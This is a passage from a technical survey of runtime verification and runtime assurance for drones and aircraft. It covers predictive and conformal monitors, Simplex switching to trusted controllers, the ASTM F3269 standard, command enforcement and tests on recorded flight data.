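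Ferrando and his co-authors tested the monitor on a simulated rover that measures radiation at five waypoints in a nuclear waste store. If a reading is orange or red, the rover must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The table compares the event at which the predictive monitor reached a verdict with the later event that made the outcome explicit.

| Mission | Requirement | Verdict | Predicted at event | Explicit at event |
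|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | The mission is eventually completed | true | 25 | 25 |
| No hazard | The rover visits all five waypoints | true | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading | The mission is eventually completed | false | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | A hazard always leads to an abort | true | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading | The mission is eventually completed | false | 13 | 15 |

The largest gain, eight events, does not depend on the model. An ordinary three-valued monitor would also return "true" at event 17, because the rover has visited the last waypoint by then and nothing can undo the visits. The gains after a hazard are only one or two events, but an ordinary monitor would never reach a verdict on "a hazard always leads to an abort". This property has the same form as the takeoff rule without a deadline, which no finite trace can settle. The model makes a verdict possible because every run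 it allows after a hazard ends in an abort.

The gains are measured in events rather than seconds, so their practical value depends on how long the drive back to the entrance takes. The verdicts also depend on the rover behaving as its model describes, so the monitor can predict an abort that follows from the model but not a jammed wheel.

Over 27 runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. Prediction took much longer with larger models. In a test with artificial, densely connected models, it took about 0.2 milliseconds per event for 10 states, 65 for 100 states and at least 700 for 200 states. Preparing the largest model took about six and a half minutes. The check against the CSP model always took less than a millisecond, so a system with a large model could keep that check even if prediction were too slow.

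### Forecasts learned from earlier runs

A physical limit determines what a drone can do but not how likely it is to do it. At minute 2 of the takeoff trace, the drone could still reach 600 ft by gaining 150 ft in each remaining minute, but it gained only 60 ft in the first minute and 90 ft in the second. A forecaster trained on earlier flights might predict an altitude of 500 ft at minute 5, which would allow a warning at minute 2. The forecast could be wrong, so the monitor needs an estimate of how large the forecaster's errors tend to be.

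Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, measure these errors on recorded runs. They use conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the calibrated thresholds for camera images:

1. Train a forecaster on some of the runs, and set K other runs aside for calibration.
2. In each calibration run i, give the forecaster only the states up to the time at which the monitor will make its prediction. Compute the rule's robustness value (its margin) twice, once with the forecast states (ρ̂ᵢ) and once with the states that really followed (ρᵢ).
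3. Calculate the score Rᵢ = ρ̂ᵢ − ρᵢ. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Choose C from the sorted scores by the same rule as for the image thresholds: it is the p-th smallest, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ and δ is the accepted risk.

For a new run with a predicted value ρ̂ and a true value ρ, it then holds that

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 calibration runs and 95% confidence, p is 100 · 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score. Suppose this score is 22 ft and the forecaster predicts a highest altitude of 630 ft, which gives a margin of 30 ft for the takeoff deadline. The lower bound on the true margin is then 30 − 22 = 8 ft. Because this bound is positive, the monitor can report with 95% confidence that the drone will meet the deadline.

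If the new run comes from the same conditions as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 lowest, in which case it is no greater than C. This proof works for any forecaster, though a poor one has larger scores and therefore a weaker bound. A bound with 95% confidence needs at least 19 other runs, and one with 99.9% confidence needs at least 999.

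If the predicted margin were only 15 ft, the bound would be −7 ft, and the monitor couldn't confirm that the drone would meet the deadline. A negative bound doesn't mean that the drone will probably miss it. To predict a violation with 95% confidence, an engineer can apply the same method to the negated formula, which reverses the sign of every score and so gives a different C.

Lindemann and his co-authors tested the method in a simulator of the F-16 fighter aircraft during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 runs and calibrated it on 5,680, with a target of 95%. In 96 of 100 test runs, the true margin was at or above the bound, and the aircraft satisfied the rule in every run in which the bound was positive. They also tested two steering controllers in a driving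 simulator, with only 200 calibration runs each. The bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller, but in one run the monitor wrongly predicted that the car would stay close enough to the centre of its lane.

A single bound on the whole formula doesn't show which part of the rule is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also describe an indirect method, which puts an error bound on the forecast for each future time step and computes the worst margin within those bounds. Because this method divides the accepted risk among all the steps, it can need many calibration runs. With 200 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids this division by scoring each run once, by its largest error relative to the typical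 error at that step.

### What the 95% means

The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs and possible new runs, not the probability that this particular flight will meet its deadline.

The share of new runs for which the bound holds depends partly on the calibration set. A set of 99 runs may happen to contain mostly easy flights and produce a C that is too small. Across sets of this size, the share varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 5,680 runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points.

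Differences between flights matter more. Suppose nine flights in ten take place in calm air, where the bound always holds, and one in ten in gusty air, where it holds only half the time. The average is 0.9 · 100% + 0.1 · 50% = 95%, as promised, but the bound is unreliable on gusty days.

The flights that the monitor confirms can also violate the specification more often than the average flight. The theorem implies that at most 5% of all flights are both confirmed and in violation. If the monitor confirms only one flight in ten, up to half of the confirmed flights could be in violation.

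*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by calibrating separately for each mode, or type of behaviour. A car at a crossroads, for example, may turn left, turn right or go straight on. The paper's method, GenQPM, uses a generative model to produce many possible futures, sorts them by mode, and calculates an interval for the robustness value in each mode. If turning right is forbidden, separate intervals show that only the right turn breaks the rule, while a single interval for all three modes is of little use because it covers both safe and unsafe values.

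The tests of GenQPM used simulated systems, with 600 starting states for calibration, 200 for testing and 300 runs from each state. The target was 90% in every mode.

| Test | Width of a single interval | Total width of separate intervals | Coverage in each mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
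| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

In three of the five tests, separate intervals were about half as wide in total. Cairoli and colleagues conclude that coverage always met the target, but in several modes it was slightly below the target, with a minimum of 86.2%. In the last test, two of the four modes were rare, and for some starting states the method had too few examples to give a finite interval. An infinite interval is useless as a forecast, but it shows a lack of data that would not be visible in a single average.

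The guarantee also covers only one prediction per run. As with several image conditions, the risks can add up, to as much as 25% for five predictions at 5% each. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bound that holds at one randomly chosen time in a run from a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Only the second is guaranteed to hold at the critical moment with the stated probability. The paper's monitor estimates current and past margins from camera images, but the distinction also applies to forecasts.

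Their work also allows rules to change without recalibration. They calibrate the margins of a fixed set of basic timed conditions together, so that all the bounds hold at once with the chosen probability. Any rule that combines these conditions with "and" and "or" then has a valid bound, because these operators don't increase errors in the margins.

### When conditions change

Like the guarantee for image thresholds, this one no longer holds when the new flight takes place under different conditions. Ice on the rotors, for example, could make every forecast too optimistic, so the new score would tend to rank near the top.

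Zhao, Hoxha and their co-authors extend the guarantee to changes of limited size. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with a probability of 97% under the old conditions has a probability of at least 97% − ε under the new ones. The monitor can therefore aim for a higher confidence during calibration and use the score with rank

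p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 99 runs, 95% confidence and ε = 0.02, the monitor uses the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. If that score were 27 ft, the bound in the takeoff example would fall from 8 ft to 3 ft. With ε = 0.04, the monitor must use the largest score, the 99th. No finite bound exists once ε reaches the accepted risk, here 0.05, however many runs are available. An engineer who wants 99% confidence can therefore only allow for a shift of less than one percentage point.

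In one experiment, the researchers added random noise to the altitude of a single simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 ft for calibration and 3.5 ft for testing. They estimated ε at 0.142 and aimed for 80% confidence. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, the robust version reached 80%, but the modest increase in noise pushed the ordinary version below that level.

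The value of ε is hard to know. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 runs under each set of conditions, but only to validate the method, and they describe ε as a tuning parameter in practice. An engineer who had 1,000 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drone swarms in which one drone may deliberately depart from the plan, and treats ε the same way. The guarantee therefore depends on the engineer's guess about how much the conditions can change.

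Another approach gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less likely each run is after deployment and weight its score accordingly. They use this to learn STL rules from data rather than for forecasting, and the method requires some data from the deployed system.

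In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a conformal forecast under much larger changes. In a simplified F-16 simulation, a learned controller set the throttle to keep the aircraft at a target speed. They compared it with two versions that had a "shield", a program that can change the controller's commands. One shield only limited how fast the throttle could move, and the other also forecast 0.6 seconds ahead with a conformal error bound. In the hardest scenario, the simulation used a different aerodynamic model, a capped throttle, noisy and delayed signals, and a sudden change in the target speed. The aircraft had to be within 2% of the target for the last five seconds.

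| Controller | Runs that satisfied the rule |
|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 12 of 20 |
| With the simple shield | 15 of 20 |
| With the conformal shield | 19 of 20 |

The conformal shield clearly did better than no shield, but with 20 runs each, its lead over the simple shield could be due to chance. Beirami and Islam regard the result as evidence of a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions. However, they calibrated the forecaster under normal conditions and measured how often the aircraft satisfied the rule, not how often the error bound held. The result is therefore evidence that the shield works as a controller, but the experiment didn't test the guarantee.

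A shield can also cause a shift itself. The calibration runs came from the learned controller alone, but the aircraft flies somewhat differently once the shield changes the throttle. Engineers who want a system to act on its forecasts should therefore calibrate on runs in which it already acts on them.

### Choosing among predicted futures

The monitors described so far use one forecast, or one set of possible futures, to predict whether the system will satisfy its rule. Many controllers generate several candidate trajectories at every step and choose one to follow. A monitor can remove the candidates that would break a rule, but which rules apply may depend on what has already happened.

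*Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) introduces Split Linear Temporal Logic (SplitLTL) for predicting violations. Each rule is a pair of formulas, one about the past and one about the future. A predicted future must satisfy the second formula only if the observed past satisfies the first.

The requirement that a drone visit waypoint A before waypoint B can be written as such a pair:

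- **Past:** the drone has never been at A.
- **Future:** the drone stays away from B until it reaches A.

Suppose the drone has visited neither waypoint and the controller proposes three routes. One goes straight to B, one goes to A and then B, and one circles in place. The monitor removes the route straight to B and keeps the other two. The circling route is acceptable because the rule uses a weak form of "until", which doesn't require the drone to reach A before the forecast ends. After the drone has visited A, the past formula is false and the monitor allows all three routes.

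The monitor for the past formula updates its result with each new observation. A statement about the future becomes a statement about the past when the order of the states is reversed, so Ulus's monitor for the future formula starts at the last predicted state and works back to the present. This lets the same fast software evaluate both formulas.

Every candidate has to be checked at every step, which can take a lot of computation. Ulus expects some systems to generate thousands of candidates with hundreds of states each, and gives processing times of tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per state. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 1,000 candidates with 300 states each would take 30 milliseconds per rule. A controller that makes ten decisions per second could check about three such rules if it did nothing else.

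Ulus presents no experiments, and SplitLTL does not guarantee that the forecasts are accurate. If the controller predicts that a route avoids B but the wind blows the drone into B, the monitor will have accepted a route that breaks the rule. Engineers could add a conformal safety margin, but they would have to calibrate it on the routes the controller chooses. A controller that picks the best of 1,000 forecasts tends to pick one that is too optimistic, so the average error over all candidates would understate the error of the chosen forecast.

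### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it guarantees | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive semantics | The verdict is right for this run | The real system stays within the model |
| Conformal prediction | On average, the bound holds in at least 1 − δ of runs | New runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, or differ by no more than an assumed ε |
| SplitLTL | An accepted future satisfies the rules as far as the forecast reaches | The run follows the predicted future |

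Predictive semantics relies on a model of the system that engineers can check during the flight, as Predictive Varanus does. A single departure from the model shows that it is wrong. Conformal prediction relies on an assumption about a whole population of runs, so one surprising flight can't confirm or refute it. Operators have to compare forecasts with outcomes over many flights to see whether the bound still holds as often as it should.

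Predictive semantics gives a stronger guarantee than forecasting, but it can be slow to reach a verdict if the model allows many behaviors. On the takeoff trace, the climb limit allows a definite verdict at minute 3, while a forecaster might give a warning at minute 2 that is sometimes wrong. The earlier warning is worth the risk of a false alarm only if the drone needs the extra minute to respond.

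## Responding to a violation in time

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case of a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to less than 8,000 ft in under ten seconds. A voice warning sounded, and the student's instructor, flying nearby, ordered a recovery three times by radio. The warnings were correct, but the only person who could act on them was unconscious. As the instructor gave the third order, an automatic system called Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

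A monitor's verdict makes a system safer only if something acts on it in time. Fisman and Sudit (2025) point out in *Runtime Consultants* that an alert after a violation may come too late to prevent the harm. The table lists the possible responses from weakest to strongest.

| Response | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | An operator receives a warning and decides what to do | An attentive operator with enough time |
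| Replan | The system drops its plan and makes a new one | A safe way to wait for the new plan |
| Switch controller | A simpler, trusted controller takes over | A state from which that controller can still keep the system safe |
| Block or change a command | Software edits commands before they reach the machine | At least one safe command at every moment |

Fisman and Sudit propose a "runtime consultant", slightly stronger than an alert, that recommends the next actions that can still satisfy the specification. If the operator does something else, the consultant adjusts its advice, much as a car's navigation system does after a missed turn.

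### Recovery by replanning

The helicopter system of Doherty and colleagues responds to a violated formula in five steps:

1. It cancels the current plan.
2. It brakes hard if necessary and then hovers.
3. It runs a recovery operator, a procedure that the designers can attach to a particular formula.
4. It gathers enough information about its surroundings to build a new initial state.
5. It calls the planner again, which makes a new plan from that state.

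The recovery operator can start emergency measures that cannot wait for the planner. It can also correct the assumption that led to the failure. For example, if the helicopter fails to take off with a carrier full of boxes, the operator can reduce the number of boxes that the planner assumes the helicopter can lift. Without that correction, the planner might produce the same plan again.

The operator can also detect that the aircraft has tried to recover from the same fault too many times. The aircraft can then try another method, give up some goals to save the rest, or ask a human for guidance. This also keeps a recurring false alarm from stalling the mission, although the aircraft may still give up a goal that it could have achieved.

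The method assumes that the aircraft can wait safely and that the planner is fast enough not to delay the mission. A helicopter can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle, which takes space. Building the new state is harder still, because a real aircraft would have to find a dropped box with its own sensors. In simulation, the software could get the box's position directly from the simulator. By 2009 the group had not yet tested this step on a real aircraft.

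NASA's ICAROUS software for drones separates the immediate response from the planning of a new route. In *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe monitors that can supply a simple manoeuvre, such as a change of heading, that is guaranteed to prevent the violation at hand. The manoeuvre may not resolve other simultaneous conflicts, so separate programs can plan a route that takes several into account. Until all conflicts are resolved, ICAROUS ignores commands from the mission software.

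### Handing control to a trusted controller

Runtime assurance goes further by keeping the safe response available throughout the flight. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces its use in aerospace to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity". A Simplex system has an untrusted controller (possibly a neural network), a trusted controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

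The trusted controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It doesn't have to do the untrusted controller's job. On a delivery drone, for example, it could brake, hover and then land. Hovering alone would not be enough, because the battery would eventually run out.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Let A be the set of allowed states, such as all positions inside a fence. Switching when the drone leaves A is too late, and it may be too late even while the drone is still in A. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller set S, which contains only states from which the trusted controller can keep the system in A indefinitely. The system must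 also remain in S while the trusted controller is running.

The decision module then repeats these steps:

1. It reads the current state and the untrusted controller's proposed command.
2. It calculates every state that the system could reach under this command before the next decision takes effect.
3. If all these states are in S, it passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, it gives control to the trusted controller.

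We can show by induction that the whole loop is safe. Suppose the system is in S now. If the command passes the check, the system will still be in S at the next decision. If it fails, the trusted controller takes over and keeps the system in S. A system that starts in S therefore never leaves it, and since S lies inside A, the system never enters a forbidden state. In temporal logic, the design maintains □(x ∈ S), where x is the state, and □(x ∈ A) follows.

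The argument assumes nothing about the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whichever controller an engineer puts there, so a new version doesn't require a new proof. But the argument does need several other premises:

| Premise | Example of how it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system starts in S | An operator turns on the safeguard when the drone is already too close to the fence |
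| The trusted controller keeps the system in S | The proof assumed a lighter load |
| The model covers everything the real system can do | A gust is stronger than the model allows |
| The measured state is accurate, or S is reduced to allow for the error | A faulty lidar indicates that a flying drone is on the ground |
| The check and the switch always finish on time | Another program overloads the processor |
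| Every state in A really is acceptable | A new crane inside the fence is missing from the map |

### How early the switch has to happen

Suppose that a drone flies towards a fence at v = 15 m/s. From the moment it crosses the monitored boundary, T = 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes take effect, and it then slows down at a = 3 m/s². The distance it needs is

v · T + v² / (2a) = 15 · 0.5 + 15² / (2 · 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m

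The monitored boundary must therefore lie at least 45 m inside the real one. The half second has to cover the time between readings, the wait for late data, the monitor's calculation, the switch and the response of the motors. Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect:

| Assumption | Distance during the delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.5 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
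| Delay of 1.5 seconds | 22.5 | 37.5 | 60.0 |
| Braking at only 2 m/s² | 7.5 | 56.3 | 63.8 |
| Drone speeds up at 3 m/s² during the delay | 7.9 | 45.4 | 53.3 |
| Speed of 5 m/s | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

The untrusted controller stays in charge until the switch takes effect, and it might be accelerating the drone towards the fence. If nothing else limits its commands, the boundary has to be 53.3 m inside the fence rather than 45 m. Any error in the measured position adds to this distance.

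A fixed boundary would also keep a slow drone unnecessarily far from the fence. If the speed stays constant during the delay, an engineer can let the boundary depend on the speed instead:

□(distance > 0.5 · speed + speed² / 6)

Here distance is the distance to the fence in metres. At 5 m/s, the drone can then come within 6.7 m of the fence. A forecast can give enough warning for a gentler response, but this boundary is still needed in case the forecast is wrong.

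For more complex machines, S has no such simple formula. If S is too large, the system is unsafe, and if it is too small, the trusted controller takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the unnecessary switches by doing the computationally demanding work in advance for many ranges of conditions. During the run, the decision module combines the results that apply to the current situation. It can also choose between several trusted controllers, since one may be able to recover from states that another cannot.

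They tested the design on a wheeled robot that follows a path, in two kinds of simulation and on real hardware. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the untrusted controller was a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The delay T should include the worst-case time, but even that would add only about 6 cm to the margin of a drone flying at 15 m/s.

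### The aviation standard

Standard F3269 from ASTM International, a standards organisation, sets requirements for runtime assurance on aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced one from 2017, and ASTM (2026) still lists it in the May 2026 volume of its standards. Compliance does not by itself certify an aircraft. Designers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the aircraft's specification and verify them. When ASTM wrote this edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with functions that had not gone through the usual aviation checks.

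The standard describes four trusted components. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for consistency with other measurements. A safety monitor selects the controller, a switch transfers control to it, and one or more recovery functions serve as trusted controllers. The aircraft must never cross the predefined bounds, and the monitor starts a recovery at a trigger threshold inside them. In the fence example, the fence is the predefined bound and the line 45 m inside it is the threshold.

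After crossing the threshold, the aircraft may return to normal operation, or the recovery function may stay in control between the two limits. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, the runtime assurance system has failed. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, especially because ASTM allows a human to serve as the recovery function. A remote pilot who needed two seconds to react would add 30 m to the 45 m in the example.

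The system protects the aircraft only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. ASTM calls this region the coverage and defines it as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where each D_RF is the set of operating conditions in which one recovery function is assured to work, and each D_M is the same for one monitor. Suppose that a drone's monitor works at any height up to 120 m, its emergency landing routine works up to 60 m, and its parachute works only from 100 m. The coverage is then 0 to 60 m and 100 to 120 m. Since the standard permits use of the system only within its coverage, the drone cannot climb through the gap to reach 100 m. The engineers have to add another recovery function or keep the drone below 60 m.

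The formula doesn't check whether the recovery function suits the failure that the monitor detects. For example, a monitor for engine failure and a recovery function that needs the engine could both cover the same height. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, therefore set a stricter condition that at every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function.

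### Changing individual commands

A switch replaces the untrusted controller even if only one of its commands was dangerous, whereas runtime enforcement edits the commands. Suppose the drone is 30 m from the fence. It can stop in time from at most 12 m/s, because it travels 6 m during the delay and 24 m while braking. If the controller commands 15 m/s, an enforcer can reduce this to 12 m/s and lower the limit further as the drone gets closer.

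Sarwar and colleagues trace enforcement to Fred Schneider's 2000 work on monitors that stop a program just before it breaks a security rule. Later enforcers could also drop commands, insert new ones, or delay commands until they were safe. Stopping or waiting may be acceptable for a program, and similar methods can block a software agent's action, but a drone in flight needs a command at every moment. Shields, which Könighofer and colleagues developed for such systems, correct a dangerous output immediately.

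The two main requirements for an enforcer are soundness, meaning that its output always satisfies the property, and transparency, meaning that it changes only commands that violate the property. An enforcer that kept a drone on the ground forever might be sound but would not be transparent.

Sarwar and colleagues specify properties with a hybrid automaton, a set of modes such as "accelerate" and "cruise". Each mode has equations for how speed and distance change, and conditions for staying in it or moving to another. The equations let the enforcer calculate when the system will reach a limit between two commands. They tested the enforcer in simulation on a faulty cruise control that sends one command per second. The car starts 95 m behind another car, which drives at a constant 50 km/h, and must stay more than 10 m away from it.

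| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | accelerate | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | none | issues the delayed command |
| 2.00 | 100.6 | accelerate | passes it on |
| 3.00 | 104.7 | accelerate | passes it on |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | none | inserts "keep this speed" |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | none | inserts "slow down" |

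The gap eventually fell below 10 m without the enforcer. With it, the gap was still 55.6 m after 15 seconds, and the car had slowed nearly to the speed of the car ahead. The average response time was 4.67 milliseconds per command.

This demonstration is limited evidence because it covers only one sequence of commands. It includes no worst-case response time. The car ahead never braked, so the test left out an obvious danger. The enforcer was also much more cautious than the 10 m rule requires. At one second, the car was slower than the one ahead and the gap was growing, yet the enforcer delayed the acceleration because the automaton permits it only above 100 m. Transparency is relative to the automaton, so an overly strict automaton leads to unnecessary interventions.

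Editing commands has practical drawbacks too. Jäger and colleagues note that a filter can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Many filters also solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver may not finish in time or may find no solution. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the trusted one as danger increases. But if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the blended command may lead straight into it.

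### Which properties can be enforced

An enforcer can guarantee a property only if every permitted state has at least one command that keeps the system in permitted states. The set S in a Simplex design meets essentially this condition. Sarwar and colleagues state a formal version, but it has to exclude the command "no change". Their automaton always allows that command, so every property would count as enforceable if it were included.

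An enforcer cannot always prevent a violation that a monitor can detect. Under the takeoff rule, for example, no command will get an overloaded drone to 600 ft within five minutes once it is in the air. An enforcer with a model of the climb rate for each load could block the takeoff command. The rule would then hold because the drone never received the command, but the parcel would not be delivered.

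Without the deadline, the rule is a liveness property, so an enforcer never reaches a point where it must act and could put off the climb forever. Fisman and Sudit describe enforcers and shields as fundamentally limited to safety properties, though an enforcer with partial information about how the system behaves can handle some liveness properties. Their runtime consultants cover both kinds of property but only give advice.

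A safe system can still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work on runtime assurance focuses on dangers such as collisions rather than on whether the vehicle can complete its mission. A drone that brakes at every fence and lands safely may have used up the time or battery charge it needed for its delivery.

### The safeguard as a new point of failure

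The monitor, the switch and the trusted controller are extra parts that can fail. They may not work when the system needs them, or they may intervene without need and cause an accident themselves, for example by opening a parachute above a road. As a rough estimate, the number of accidents per flight hour is

λ · p + s · q

where λ is the rate of situations that would cause an accident without the safeguard, p is the probability that the safeguard fails in such a situation, s is the rate of unnecessary interventions, and q is the probability that one of these causes an accident.

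Suppose dangerous situations occur once every 1,000 hours and the safeguard fails in one in 100 of them. It also intervenes unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes an accident. The drone then has one accident every 50,000 hours, compared with one every 1,000 without the safeguard. But if one in ten unnecessary interventions caused an accident, the drone would be slightly less safe than without the safeguard. The objection is therefore right about some designs, particularly those with frequent false alarms and a dangerous fallback.

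Shared causes of failure can also make p much larger than tests of the separate parts suggest. If a fifth of the dangerous situations came from a faulty sensor that the monitor also used, the safeguard would miss all of those, and the rate in the original example would rise to about one accident in 4,600 hours. Copies of the same software don't help, since they contain the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

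Several other measures reduce the risk. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the safeguard's components need the level of assurance that aviation rules would demand of the function they protect against. This is feasible because the components can be much simpler than that function. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle component failures, have the recovery function's output ready when the monitor selects it, and prevent harmful jolts during the switch. It also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth. In the fence example, an engineer could do this by returning control only when the drone has, say, 10 m more room than it needs to stop.

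Isolating the monitor on separate hardware also helps. In *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations* (2020), a thesis from Virginia Tech, monitors generated from LTL formulas run on an isolated configurable chip and trigger a recovery action after a violation. Model checking verified the final implementation of this last safeguard. A second fallback can help if the first fails. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot backed by an automatic recovery function and a human pilot who can take over from either.

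Even with these measures, the quality of the untrusted controller matters. If a software update made dangerous situations ten times as frequent, λ · p would be ten times as large, even though the proof about S had not changed. For this reason, ASTM advises designers not to substitute runtime assurance for good design of the function it protects against.

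## Evidence from aircraft and flight data

A safeguard reduces accidents only if its monitor rarely misses a dangerous situation and rarely raises a false alarm. No proof supplies these two rates, because they depend on the sensors, the rules and the faults that actually occur. Researchers have looked for evidence in four settings:

- **Log replay:** the monitor receives recorded data from an earlier flight.
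- **Simulation:** a program imitates the aircraft and its surroundings.
- **Hardware test:** the real flight computer runs in a laboratory while a program simulates the flight.
- **Live flight:** the monitor runs while the aircraft is in the air.

Replaying recorded flight data exposes a monitor to real sensor noise, but the monitor's verdicts can't change the rest of the flight. A simulation can include any fault that someone thinks to add. Only a live flight exposes the monitor to everything that affects it in service, but most flights have no failures.

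Doherty and colleagues at Linköping tested only the flight-related rules in the air, on their Yamaha RMAX helicopter, and few failures arose. Most of their evidence therefore comes from simulation, where the monitor had to detect both faults that the researchers injected and faults that happened by accident. The accidental faults are more convincing evidence because nobody chose them to suit the rules.

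### Sensor faults in recorded data

Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann ran the R2U2 monitor on recorded data from a flight of NASA's Swift aircraft in which the laser altimeter had failed. The laser altimeter indicated a descent while the other instruments indicated a climb. A temporal-logic rule can detect such a disagreement but can't determine which instrument is wrong, so R2U2 passed its verdicts to a Bayesian network. The network's estimated probability that the laser altimeter was healthy fell from 70% to 8%.

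The odds that the altimeter was healthy fell from 7 to 3 in favour to about 12 to 1 against. Under the network's probabilities, the evidence was therefore roughly 27 times more likely with a broken altimeter than with a healthy one. The network identified the right instrument, but engineers estimated those probabilities in advance, so the 8% is only as reliable as their estimates.

In 2020, Baumeister and colleagues tested a monitor on replayed logs from superARTIS, a German Aerospace Center helicopter. A computer identical to the one on the aircraft processed the sensor data at the original rate, so the monitor's input was the same as in flight. The team had scheduled a flight test but not yet carried it out.

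One log came from a reconnaissance mission in which the helicopter repeatedly crossed its geofence, the virtual boundary of the permitted flight area. The monitor detected all twelve crossings, but this is a small sample. A monitor that missed one crossing in five would have a 7% chance of detecting twelve in a row.

The twelve crossings also did not reveal a gap in the rule as printed in the paper. The rule draws a line through the aircraft's last two positions and calculates where it meets each side of the fence. This calculation divides by the change in latitude, so the rule handles steps with no change in latitude separately. For these steps, it uses the aircraft's current latitude for the meeting point and requires that value to lie strictly between the last two latitudes. No value can, because the two latitudes are equal, so an aircraft that crossed the fence while flying due east or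 west would not set off an alarm.

Another log came from an aircraft that someone pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard. Satellite signals bounced off the enclosure, and the GPS receiver's speed readings were wrong by up to 1.5 metres per second. The monitor reported 113 violations of rules about the receiver alone. It raised another 36 alarms because the receiver's readings did not match those of the inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation.

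The GPS errors were real, but the 149 alarms came from fewer than 149 faults, because many had the same cause, such as too few satellites in view. Nobody can calculate how many of the alarms were false without an independent record of when the receiver was wrong. An operator who received 149 alarms about one faulty sensor might stop paying attention to them.

Another project ran rules for a drone traffic-management system on real flight data that it had supplemented. Adding data to a log lets engineers test a rule on situations that did not occur in the original flights. However, someone who adds a violation usually knows which rule it should break, so detecting it is weaker evidence than detecting an unplanned fault.

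### Simulated attacks on a NASA drone

Rozier, Schumann and Patrick Moosbrugger tested whether R2U2 could detect attacks on NASA's DragonEye, a small aircraft with a wingspan of 1.1 m. Most of the tests used the original flight computer in a laboratory. R2U2 ran on a separate FPGA board.

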